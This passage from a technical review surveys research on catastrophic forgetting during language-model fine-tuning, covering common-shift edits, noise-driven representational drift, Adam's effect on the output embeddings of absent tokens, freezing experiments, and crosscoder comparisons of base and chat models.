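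The edit also makes the model forget many of its new facts, so it might just undo some of the training. Palit and colleagues tested this by comparing each edited model with the unedited model at the point in training where it recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when both recalled 21% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 81%. At 34% of the new facts, the figures were 88% and 73%, and at 66% they were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than undo training, but part of its benefit could be had by stopping earlier. At step 400, the edit raised recall of old facts by 24 points to 79%, and stopping earlier would have achieved 17 of those points.

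Forgetting of the invented people also reversed itself less cleanly than the three phases suggest. At step 400, recall was still 49 points below its starting level, and the edit restored 32 of those points. If the edit mainly removes the common shift, much of that shift was still present at step 400. It is uncertain whether the edit still does this so late in training, because in the biography transformers the effect of the same edit matched the common shift less and less as fine-tuning went on.

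A related edit works for LoRA. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", prominent singular directions of the fine-tuned weights that resemble none in the original weights. When they scaled the top intruder in each matrix of a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics down to 30% of its strength, forgetting fell by 33.3% and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Their control was stronger, since scaling down *original* directions of similar size increased forgetting. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the effect as widely replicated. But full fine-tuning, the method used on OLMo, produced almost no intruders. The LoRA edit also decomposes the whole fine-tuned matrix, while the OLMo edit decomposes only the change from fine-tuning. So the LoRA result is evidence that a few directions can cause much of the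 forgetting, but not that a common shift is responsible.

### Generalizing to new facts and recovering old ones

Palit and colleagues infer a trade-off from the two OLMo runs. When the subjects of the new facts share something that helps predict their answers, the common direction helps the model learn those facts. At step 80, the model recalled 46% of the product facts but only 3% of the facts about invented people. But the shift still helps predict those answers after the model has learned the new facts, so training never removes it and the old facts stay hidden.

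The trade-off concerns recovery, not the total amount of forgetting. The product run never recovered, yet it retained more old facts than the invented-people run at steps 80 and 400. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. For example, the answers about products are 407 different manufacturers, while the answers about the invented people come from pools of 66. A cleaner test would use the same invented people twice, once with random employers and once with employers that depend on their surnames.

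They also describe their simple memory as deliberately extreme and expect normalization to produce a weaker recovery on real data. The collapse may be more general, but they studied only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report independent evidence of a common shift in larger models, though not of its effect on old facts. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The average change in activity over the first few tokens of unrelated web text often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data. In three smaller models, they replaced the activity along this average direction with the original model's activity. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Training a model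 for general chat left little or no such trace, so a strong common shift may come mainly from narrow data.

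## Fast change of behaviour and slow drift of representations

Palit and colleagues studied models that had to learn new facts. Fine-tuning can also narrow what a model does without teaching it anything new, for example when a model trained on English and French is trained further on English alone. Luo, Lee and colleagues study this case in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They find that the model soon stops producing whatever the new data leave out, but can still interpret it for much longer. They attribute the fast loss of production to a steady gradient, and the slow loss of interpretation to random noise that accumulates in the weights.

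### A grammar with known rules

Their main experiments use the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that generates each sequence as a tree. It starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces each symbol with a pair of symbols, four times in total, to produce 16 tokens. Each symbol has several possible expansions, called synonyms. With six per symbol, the grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. No two symbols share an expansion, so every sequence has exactly one tree, and the researchers know which hidden symbols a model should infer from the sequence.

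Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions of each symbol. The loss had no special penalty on the other three expansions.

The generation test measures how often the model's own sequences use deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, they do so half the time. The representation probe takes a sequence built from kept rules, replaces one expansion with a deleted synonym, and compares the model's final hidden states for the two versions. If the model treats the synonyms as the same symbol, the overlap between the states is close to 1. The baseline is the overlap when the symbol itself is replaced with a different one.

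A third test measures how well the model predicts the last token when the rules directly above that token were kept but the rest of the sequence uses deleted rules. To do well, the model has to interpret deleted rules without producing any.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to read hidden symbols from sequences of kept rules, then tested it on deleted rules. A common problem with probes is that their success can come from their own training examples. That can't explain this probe's success on deleted rules, because its training data included none of them.

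### Two timescales

The model's use of deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting at the bottom of the tree and ending at the root. The overlap between synonyms stayed close to 1 during this period. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time for all three probed levels. Predictions from deleted rules in context got worse at the same point.

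The model's continuations changed in the same way. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, it usually completed the sequence with kept rules that fitted. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote second halves that fitted no rule, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

They also retrained copies of one model on the full grammar. Copies saved after the fast change but before the slow one relearned the deleted rules at the top three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. Copies saved after the slow change kept this advantage only at the root. But relearning started to take longer while the linear probe still worked almost perfectly, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore mean that fine-tuning has suppressed a behaviour more strongly,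 even if the model has lost none of the underlying knowledge.

### Steady gradients and accumulated noise

The two changes respond differently to the learning rate η. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each step changes a weight by roughly η. If t steps all go in the same direction, the weight moves by about ηt. If their directions are random, the steps partly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t because the squares of the steps add up to tη².

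Moving a weight by a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps with a steady gradient and (D/η)² steps with noise. If a steady gradient causes suppression and noise causes the loss of representations, dividing the learning rate η by 3 should make suppression take about 3 times as many steps and the loss of representations about 9 times as many.

Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The suppression curves for the three rates coincided when plotted against ηt, and the curves for both probes did so when plotted against η²t. Late in fine-tuning, the weights' total distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t.

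The same arithmetic suggests that a lower learning rate disturbs old representations less, even if training lasts longer to compensate. Cutting η by a factor of 9 and training for 9 times as many steps leaves ηt unchanged but reduces η√t to a third of its original value.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives a more exact version of the rule for RMSprop, a close relative of Adam. If the average gradient g is much smaller than the noise σ, then after t steps a weight has moved by ηtg/σ on average, with a random spread of η√t. The average movement exceeds the random spread once t exceeds (σ/g)². If the average gradient is 1% of the noise, that takes 10,000 steps. Noise can therefore dominate a very long run only if the average gradient in the relevant directions is almost zero.

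The noise remains after the model has learned the task. The next token in the grammar is often unpredictable, so even a perfect model makes errors on individual examples, and these errors cancel only on average.

### Is the drift random?

A delay proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, is good evidence that noise causes the slow change, but it doesn't show that the change has no preferred direction. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches without Adam's rescaling. When η is small, SGD takes about 1/η steps to get close to a set of weights that all minimise the loss. Noise then moves the weights along this set over about 1/η² steps, and nothing pushes them back. Part of this movement can be systematic, for example toward weights where the loss curves less sharply. *Adam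 Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) extends the theory to Adam.

A distance that grows as √t fits a random walk better than a systematic drift, which would make the distance grow in proportion to t. But the distance was measured across all the weights together, so the measurement could hide a small systematic drift that causes much of the damage to the representations.

Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the average gradient. They dropped a wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest score, the point at which it is about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, yet the representations deteriorated exactly as before. This rules out continued suppression as the cause. The test doesn't remove every average gradient, because the model could still be improving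 its predictions among the kept rules.

Noise can change representations in much simpler networks too. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) found that randomly choosing training examples was enough to cause drift. They also found that representations of frequent inputs drifted more slowly because training tends to preserve them. Deleted rules never appear in the fine-tuning data, so this effect should protect them least.

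*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term "representational drift" only for lasting changes that leave performance on a task unaffected. By that definition, the slow change is drift for the kept rules but forgetting for the deleted ones.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

If movement away from the pretrained weights destroys the representations, limiting that movement should preserve them. Luo and colleagues added a pull toward the pretrained weights θ₀ after each update:

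θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls toward zero:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Neither changed how quickly the model stopped producing deleted rules. The pull toward θ₀ eventually stopped the weights from moving further away. A strong enough pull kept the linear probe almost perfectly accurate for the whole run, and even the weakest delayed the drop in accuracy. This fits the noise explanation. If the updates were purely random steps of size η, the pull would keep each weight within about √(η/2λ) of its old value, so a stronger pull would allow less drift.

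Weight decay had the opposite effect. It moves the weights substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. When noise would have taken longer than this to erase the representations, they disappeared in about 1/(ηλ) steps. Lowering the learning rate then protects them less, because cutting it by a factor of 3 makes them last only 3 times as long instead of 9. Masip and colleagues also identify weight decay as a risk for features that contribute little to the new task.

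### What sets the speed of suppression

The time until suppression grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the level in the tree and k is the number of expansions that fine-tuning kept for each symbol. With k = 3, the root took about five times as long as the bottom level.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the initial gradient is weaker for higher levels. They analyse a model whose features stay fixed while a linear readout learns. Its first step changes each token's score in proportion to the change in that token's correct probability. At the bottom level, cutting six expansions to three changes the probability of a possible next token from about 1/6 to either 1/3 or 0. At higher levels, many chains of rules connect the context to the next token. Their effects average out, so deleting rules changes the probabilities less. If each symbol originally had m expansions and there are v symbols, the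 typical change is

δ_ℓ ≈ √((1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ) / v)

When k is much smaller than m, this is proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2). The proposed timescale follows if suppression time is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient. The main experiments kept half the rules, so k wasn't much smaller than m. For k = 3 and m = 6, the full formula predicts that the root takes 3.8 times as long as the bottom level, compared with 5.2 for the simplified one.

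This argument can also hold for Adam, even though Adam normalizes the gradient's size. When noise dominates, the average movement is still proportional to g under Malladi and colleagues' formula.

The more serious problem is that the linear theory works only at the bottom level. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised version of the transformer, bottom-level suppression began at the same time as in the real model, but higher levels took longer. Predictions at those levels depend on combinations of hidden symbols, which a linear readout of existing features can't represent. The gradient has also changed by the time the model has adapted at the bottom level. Some features must therefore adapt even during the fast phase, although the model still represents synonyms alike. It is not yet known why the simple rule still fits the real model at every level.

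### French, Turkish and Python

In a natural-language test, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, using machine translation to supply the other language. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model's French output dropped sharply well before step 100.

The model's representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps. From then on, its hidden states for normal French sentences became more like those for sentences with shuffled words. Coherent context had until then helped the model's predictions in French as much as in English, but by the end of fine-tuning it hardly helped in French at all. A copy from step 100 relearned French almost immediately, while copies from step 1,000 onward needed nearly as much training as a model that had been trained only on English.

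The pattern also appeared when the researchers kept French and removed English, when they left out weight decay, and when they replaced French with Turkish, whose syntax is much less like that of English. Each condition had only one fine-tuning run.

These experiments support the order of events more strongly than they support noise as the cause. The gap between the two changes was much smaller than in the grammar, and Luo and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate. At the rate they used, 0.00006, noise would move a weight by only about 0.0006 in 100 steps, while a steady gradient could move it by 0.006. In the grammar, noise took far longer to do visible damage, even at a higher learning rate. A steady gradient therefore more likely caused the early damage to French.

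The evidence from larger models is weaker still. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, on Python files rewritten to use only one style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation in only some cases. These runs lasted 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. If the η²t rule carried over, they would produce only as much drift as 2,700 steps at the main rate in the grammar experiments, so they may have been too short to test it.

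### Drift and the erosion of individual facts

The slow loss in the grammar resembles the fact-specific erosion that Palit and colleagues found in factual recall, because both build up gradually and nothing reverses them. According to the two theories, however, their causes differ. Erosion comes from errors on the new facts, so it would happen even without noise, and it pulls the model's answers for old facts toward those for similar new ones.

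Erosion should slow as the model learns the new facts and its errors vanish. Noise-driven drift can continue long after the model has learned the task, because the next token remains unpredictable. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 3 should make erosion take about 3 times as long and drift about 9 times as long.

The type of new data also matters. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones, the model stopped using information from that level and those above it, then relearned level by level. Their probe used only the new grammar, so it doesn't show how much of the old representation survived.

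Erosion and drift are probably separate processes, but both could occur in the same fine-tuning run. Palit and colleagues trained their biography transformers with a version of Adam on random batches, so noise may have contributed to the erosion they measured. They varied the learning rate to study the timing and depth of the collapse, not the slow decline that followed. Plotting that decline against both ηt and η²t would help show which process dominates.

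## Rare words, output embeddings and the Adam optimizer

Adam rescales gradients, so even a very weak gradient can move a weight by nearly a full step if it keeps pointing the same way. This matters for words that the new data rarely or never contain. When a mostly English model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are never the correct next token, but the softmax still includes them in every prediction. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting here to the output embeddings of such tokens.

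### How training pushes absent words down

Each prediction produces a gradient for the output embedding u_t of every token t in the vocabulary:

∂L/∂u_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

The bracketed term is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score, which is p_t − 1 for the correct token y and p_t for every other token. Because this term multiplies the final vector h, an update moves the correct token's output embedding toward h and moves every other output embedding away from h in proportion to its token's probability. A token that never appears in the new data is never correct, so its output embedding only moves away from h. An input embedding, by contrast, gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text.

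The small pushes add up if the final vectors for different contexts share a direction. Han and colleagues compared the average final vector on the new text with the main direction in which the absent tokens' embeddings moved. The cosine similarity was 0.40 in one setting and 0.65 in another, while chance would give about 0.03 or less. Both values fell below 0.7, the threshold they had set in advance for a good prediction, so the average vector explains only part of the movement.

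Under plain gradient descent, the push would fade as the token's probability fell. This is what happened in Palit and colleagues' simple memory, where the output embeddings of the old answers hardly moved during the collapse. Adam's update largely removes this brake:

Δθ = −η (m / (√v + ε) + λθ)

Here m is a running average of a weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, λ sets the weight decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is always g, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the weight moves by almost the full learning rate η whether g is 0.01 or 0.000001.

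The constant ε can restore the brake, because it multiplies a consistent step by √v/(√v + ε). The table shows how much of the step remains for two weights:

| √v | ε = 10⁻⁸ (the default) | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 83% | 0.05% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.95% | 17% |

The first row is typical of output embeddings and the second of the layers below them, which Han and colleagues call the body. After fine-tuning on Korean, the median √v in six models was between 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ in the output embeddings, and between 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the body. One value of ε can therefore nearly stop updates to most output embeddings while the body keeps learning. Even the default ε cuts the step by about half at the lowest of these medians, which comes from OLMo-2-1B.

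### Independent evidence about Adam

In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) find the same effect of Adam on rare tokens in pre-training. They show that the average output embedding stays fixed under plain gradient descent but shifts under Adam, because rare tokens have a smaller v and so take larger steps relative to their gradients. When the researchers gave all tokens the same v, the shift almost disappeared.

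A shift shared by the whole vocabulary does no harm by itself if the model keeps its input and output embeddings separate, because it changes every score by the same amount. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) makes this point and examines how rare tokens move relative to the others. One experiment trained a small model on artificial data in which half the vocabulary never occurred. The average log-probability of the unused tokens ended at −13.5 with gradient descent and −27.4 with Adam, so Adam left them about a million times less likely than gradient descent did.

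Tokens that appear occasionally are also at risk. When one appears, its large gradient raises v, which shrinks the upward step. Then v decays, and the downward steps grow. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average m, Kar calculates where the token's probability settles if it appears once every N steps. As a fraction of its true frequency, this is approximately

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = N(1 − β₂)

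The setting β₂ determines how slowly v decays. With β₂ = 0.999, a token has to be missing for about 1,000 steps to reach κ = 1, but with β₂ = 0.95 it takes only 20. The formula gives 77% for κ = 1 and 3% for κ = 10. When rare tokens appeared at random intervals in Kar's simulations, the bias was even larger at high κ. Kar tested this only in small artificial models.

### Freezing one group of weights during training

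Han and colleagues tested whether the movement of the output embeddings causes forgetting by preventing that movement. They first fine-tuned each model on 40 million tokens of Korean and recorded √v for every weight. They then repeated the training while holding one group of weights at its original values. Each group consisted of the input embeddings, output embeddings or body weights whose √v fell in a certain range.

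Forgetting here means the average increase in loss on English text and code. An increase of 0.69 means the model gives the correct token roughly half the probability it used to. The table shows how much freezing each group reduced forgetting, with the change in how much Korean the model learned in brackets.

| Model | Output embeddings with √v below 10⁻⁶ | Equal number of body weights | Most effective range in the body |
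|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 11.2% (+7.5%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | 0.4% (+0.2%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 2.9% (−0.4%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 4.4% (−0.4%) | 36.9% (−8.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 12.3% (−9.4%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |

Freezing the low-gradient output embeddings removed 31–51% of the forgetting at no cost to learning. Freezing input embeddings in the same range changed forgetting by less than two percentage points in the four models that store the two separately. (Qwen2.5-0.5B uses one table for both.)

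The last column complicates the paper's claim that forgetting "lives" in the output embeddings. In four of the five models, freezing part of the body removed more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. However, these parts contain far more weights, and freezing them reduced new learning by 9% to 41%. The experiment therefore shows that the output embeddings cause some forgetting that training can avoid without sacrificing new learning, but not that they cause most forgetting.

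In a second comparison, on Qwen with 1% of old data mixed into training, freezing a random 96.6% of the output embeddings removed 66.4% of the forgetting but reduced learning by 4.4%. Freezing the same number of embeddings, but for the rarest tokens, removed 68.2% of the forgetting and reduced learning by only 0.2%. Choosing the rarest tokens therefore preserved more of the learning, while retention depended mostly on how many embeddings were frozen.

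### Estimating the risk by counting tokens

If missing words cause the damage, researchers should be able to estimate the risk before training. Han and colleagues define *vocabulary deficiency* as the share of positions in old text whose correct next token appears fewer than 1,000 times as a correct token in the new data. Under the Pythia tokenizer, the deficiency is 63.2% for Korean, 55.9% for code and 33.9% for mathematics.

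In all three models tested, training on mathematics caused the least forgetting and training on Korean the most, with code in between. In Pythia-410M, the loss on old text rose by 0.043 after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. The Korean run used a higher learning rate, which exaggerates the gap between code and Korean. At that rate, training on code raised the loss by 0.325, about half as much as Korean.

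Three kinds of data are too few to establish a general rule. The measure also doesn't predict forgetting well across models. Its rank correlation with forgetting in ten configurations was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold that Han and colleagues had set. Token counts can help someone compare datasets for one model, but not estimate how much that model will forget.

### Raising ε for the output layer

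Raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ in the output layer alone is simpler than freezing, which requires a list of weights or tokens. With Korean data, this change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The increase in loss on old data fell from 0.629 to 0.202 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 1.137 to 0.689 in OLMo-2-1B, and from 0.101 to 0.035 in Pythia-12B. On average, the models learned Korean slightly better than without the change.

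Han and colleagues got similar results when they froze the embeddings of rare tokens or updated an embedding only when its token appeared in the current batch. This suggests that the results come from stopping the drift rather than from ε itself. They used AdamW, a version of Adam, for all their models, so they didn't directly test how much less a model would forget with plain gradient descent.

Methods that restrict all the weights did worse. In Qwen, strongly pulling the weights toward their old values removed 64.3% of the forgetting but also removed 15.4% of the learning, while raising ε removed 69.5% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing the bottom six layers made forgetting slightly worse.

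The benefit also appears in benchmark scores. In a test with slightly different settings, Pythia-6.9B trained on mathematical text with 1% of old data mixed in. Its average score on five general benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the default ε, but only to 65.4% with ε = 10⁻⁵ in the output layer.

Raising ε doesn't rescue a training run that collapses. Pythia-160M collapsed at the learning rate where it learned the most Korean. Its loss on old data rose by 3.1, and raising ε made forgetting 22% worse. At a learning rate 30 times lower, raising ε reduced forgetting by 74%. Results for Pythia-410M depended heavily on the random seed. Raising ε reduced forgetting by an average of 44% in three runs, with better learning of Korean, but by 33% in six runs, with 7% worse learning. In two of the six, raising ε prevented little forgetting and the model also learned less.

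### Why repairs after training fail

In the three models that Han and colleagues examined after training on Korean, the embeddings of absent tokens drifted largely along a single direction, which accounted for 66–81% of their squared movement. Subtracting part or all of this shared drift after training recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing all of it made the models worse at Korean, and OLMo-2-1B ended up predicting Korean less well than before fine-tuning.

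Restoring the embeddings completely after training can do even more harm. In Qwen, with 1% of old data mixed in, freezing the rarest tokens' embeddings throughout training removed 68% of the forgetting. When Han and colleagues instead reset the embeddings of never-seen tokens after training, forgetting increased by 69%. The original values helped only if the rest of the model had trained alongside them.

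Their explanation is that other changes during training compensate for the drift, so an edit that removes only the drift leaves those changes unbalanced. When they kept the shared direction but removed the rest of the absent tokens' movement, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, which supports some compensation within the embeddings. Their evidence for compensation in the body was inconclusive.

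In Palit and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2 1B, by contrast, removing the top singular direction from the changes to attention and feed-forward matrices restored many old facts. A large, shared direction isn't necessarily safe to remove, and its effect may depend on which weights contain it.

### LoRA with a trainable output layer

LoRA normally leaves the output layer unchanged, which makes it a useful test of the theory. Han and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Korean with the output layer frozen, trainable, or trainable with a raised ε. The table gives the increase in old loss.

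| Model | Output layer frozen | Output layer trainable | Trainable, with raised ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.121 | 2.820 | 0.252 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.062 | 1.018 | 0.077 |

Making the output layer trainable multiplied forgetting by 23 in Qwen and by 16 in TinyLlama. Raising Adam's ε removed more than 90% of this forgetting, and both models also learned the most Korean with this setup. In Qwen, making the output layer trainable also stopped it from sharing weights with the input embeddings. This change can't fully explain the extra forgetting, because TinyLlama keeps the two sets of weights separate from the start.

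The frozen output layer doesn't account for all of LoRA's protection. LoRA used a learning rate ten times higher than ordinary fine-tuning. At this rate, training all of TinyLlama's weights except the output layer, without LoRA, still increased the old loss by 5.13. LoRA must therefore also have prevented a lot of damage by limiting the other updates to small added matrices.

### When the new data contain no new words

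The output embeddings contribute much less to forgetting when the new data use familiar vocabulary. Han and colleagues compared instruction tuning on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, with KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. Raising ε in the output layer reduced forgetting by 6–15% with Alpaca and 30–43% with KoAlpaca. With Alpaca, freezing the feed-forward blocks reduced forgetting by 28–45%, but also reduced learning by 4–15%.

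They also tried raising ε in the body. With Alpaca, this removed 35.6% of Qwen's forgetting with almost no loss of learning. It removed 32.5% of Pythia-1.4B's forgetting, but Pythia lost 6.7% of its learning. An absent token's output embedding learns nothing useful from the new data, so slowing its updates usually doesn't reduce learning, but a weight in the body may hold old knowledge and also be needed for something new.

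The output-embedding account doesn't explain some of the KoAlpaca results well. Freezing all the attention weights removed 42.7% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 30.2% in Pythia-1.4B, with almost no loss of learning. Raising ε removed 29.8% and 33.1%, so freezing attention reduced forgetting more in the smaller model and slightly less in the larger one. Attention may therefore cause some forgetting independently of the output embeddings, although freezing it also changes the final vectors and so the gradients that reach the output embeddings.

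In the same two models, freezing the *whole* output layer slightly increased forgetting. Han and colleagues suggest that this also blocks useful adjustments to the embeddings of common tokens, but the editing experiment they cite changed only the embeddings of absent tokens. When TinyLlama trained on ordinary Korean text, freezing the whole layer worked as well as raising ε and removed 47% of the forgetting. It is still unclear why the same freeze failed in instruction tuning.

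### Why studies disagree about where forgetting happens

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different data. Zheng and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing the bottom layers of models learning invented English biographies, where missing vocabulary was probably not the main problem. The same method failed on Korean.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, appear to locate forgetting in the feed-forward blocks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on English questions, half about facts it knew and half about facts it didn't, and then tested it on other facts it had known:

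| Trained weights | New facts learned | Old facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention weights preserved the old facts, but the model also learned almost none of the new ones. When all the weights were trained on data without unknown facts, the model retained 95.8% of the old facts. Freezing the feed-forward blocks may therefore have helped mainly by preventing the learning that causes forgetting. Tests with smaller groups of weights also suggest that forgetting depends more on how much a model learns than on which module stays frozen.

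The effects of freezing a very large part of a model are especially hard to interpret. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell sharply once about 95% of the weights were frozen, but explicitly states that this is not treated as evidence of a single cause. A fair comparison should freeze the same number of weights in different parts of the model and report how much the model still learns, as Han and colleagues did in their main experiment.

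Other studies look for forgetting by measuring which weights move most or have conflicting gradients. These measurements can miss the cause. In the two-weight memory, for example, the larger change did no damage to the old fact. How far a weight moves is even less informative with Adam, because the distance depends so little on the size of the gradient. Over 120 steps in Pythia-410M, weights with small gradients (√v below 10⁻⁶) moved 72% as far on average as weights with large ones (√v above 10⁻⁴).

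Freezing instead tests whether the model would have forgotten less if those weights had stayed the same. The shares of forgetting measured in separate freezing experiments don't have to add up to 100%. If changes in two modules cause damage only in combination, freezing either module prevents all of it, so each module's share is 100%. If either change is enough to cause all the damage, freezing only one module prevents none of it, and both shares are 0%. Telling these cases apart would require freezing both modules together.

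*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen Imanov, 2026) looks relevant but shouldn't count as evidence on either side. Its first version attributed forgetting to attention in the lower layers, citing gradients and layer-freezing experiments in closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The commercial interfaces to those models don't expose gradients or let users freeze layers. A later version reports different experiments on twenty models and places the largest changes in the middle feed-forward blocks and expert-routing components.

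## What comparing models before and after fine-tuning shows about features

Freezing experiments can show which weights contribute to forgetting, but not what those weights encoded. To find out, researchers compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning, which requires deciding which old and new features correspond.

The simplest way to compare the models is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each, then pair features whose vectors point in similar directions. A feature without a partner would count as new or lost. However, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature may therefore lack a partner because of how the autoencoders were trained, even if the models don't differ.

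### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder, the tool that Masip and colleagues used on their vision transformer, avoids the pairing step by training one dictionary on both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use it to compare a base model with its chat version. From the two models' activity at the same layer, h_base and h_chat, the shared encoder computes one strength, fⱼ, for each dictionary entry, or latent. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activity as Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ plus a constant. Training reduces both rebuilding errors plus a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on any given input:

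μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

Because the two models share the strengths, any difference between them has to appear in the decoder vectors. Researchers compare the vectors' lengths with a score from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | New |
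| 1 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | None of these |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as new if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They count it as lost if Δ is at most 0.1 and as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A latent whose vector halves in length during fine-tuning falls outside all three categories. Δ also doesn't measure direction, so a latent whose vector turned by 90 degrees without changing length would count as shared.

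### Why shared features can look new or lost

The usual sparsity penalty can produce false differences between the models in two ways. First, it can shrink a vector to zero. Suppose a latent has strength 1, and its ideal vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the loss for each vector is ½(ideal length − d)² + 0.4d, the best lengths are 0.6 and 0. The true Δ is 0.8, but the crosscoder gives 1, so a feature that the base model already had looks entirely new.

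Second, the crosscoder can split one shared feature into two latents, one for each model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors, so it is the same for one latent with two vectors as for two latents with one vector each. The split then looks like one lost feature and one new feature, even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by checking whether a supposedly new latent also helped explain the base model's activity. For each latent, they found the number β_base that made β_base fⱼdⱼ_chat best fit the base model's activity, calculated β_chat the same way for the chat model, and took the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They calculated this ratio separately for the activity the crosscoder had reconstructed and the activity it had missed, which distinguishes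 splitting from shrinkage.

They also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent contributions in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. This rule discourages splitting a feature, because a split feature takes up two of the limited places. The table shows how many latents each method labelled as new and, in brackets, how many of those had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore probably false.

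| Comparison | Usual penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 (58) | 0 |

Under the usual penalty, two thirds of the features that appeared to be new in Gemma were false. Only 13 latents from that crosscoder had ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents below 0.2 and 2,035 below 0.6, so it found more chat-specific features than the Δ score alone suggests. The number of features counted as new depends heavily on how much trace of them is allowed in the base model.

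### What the new chat features do

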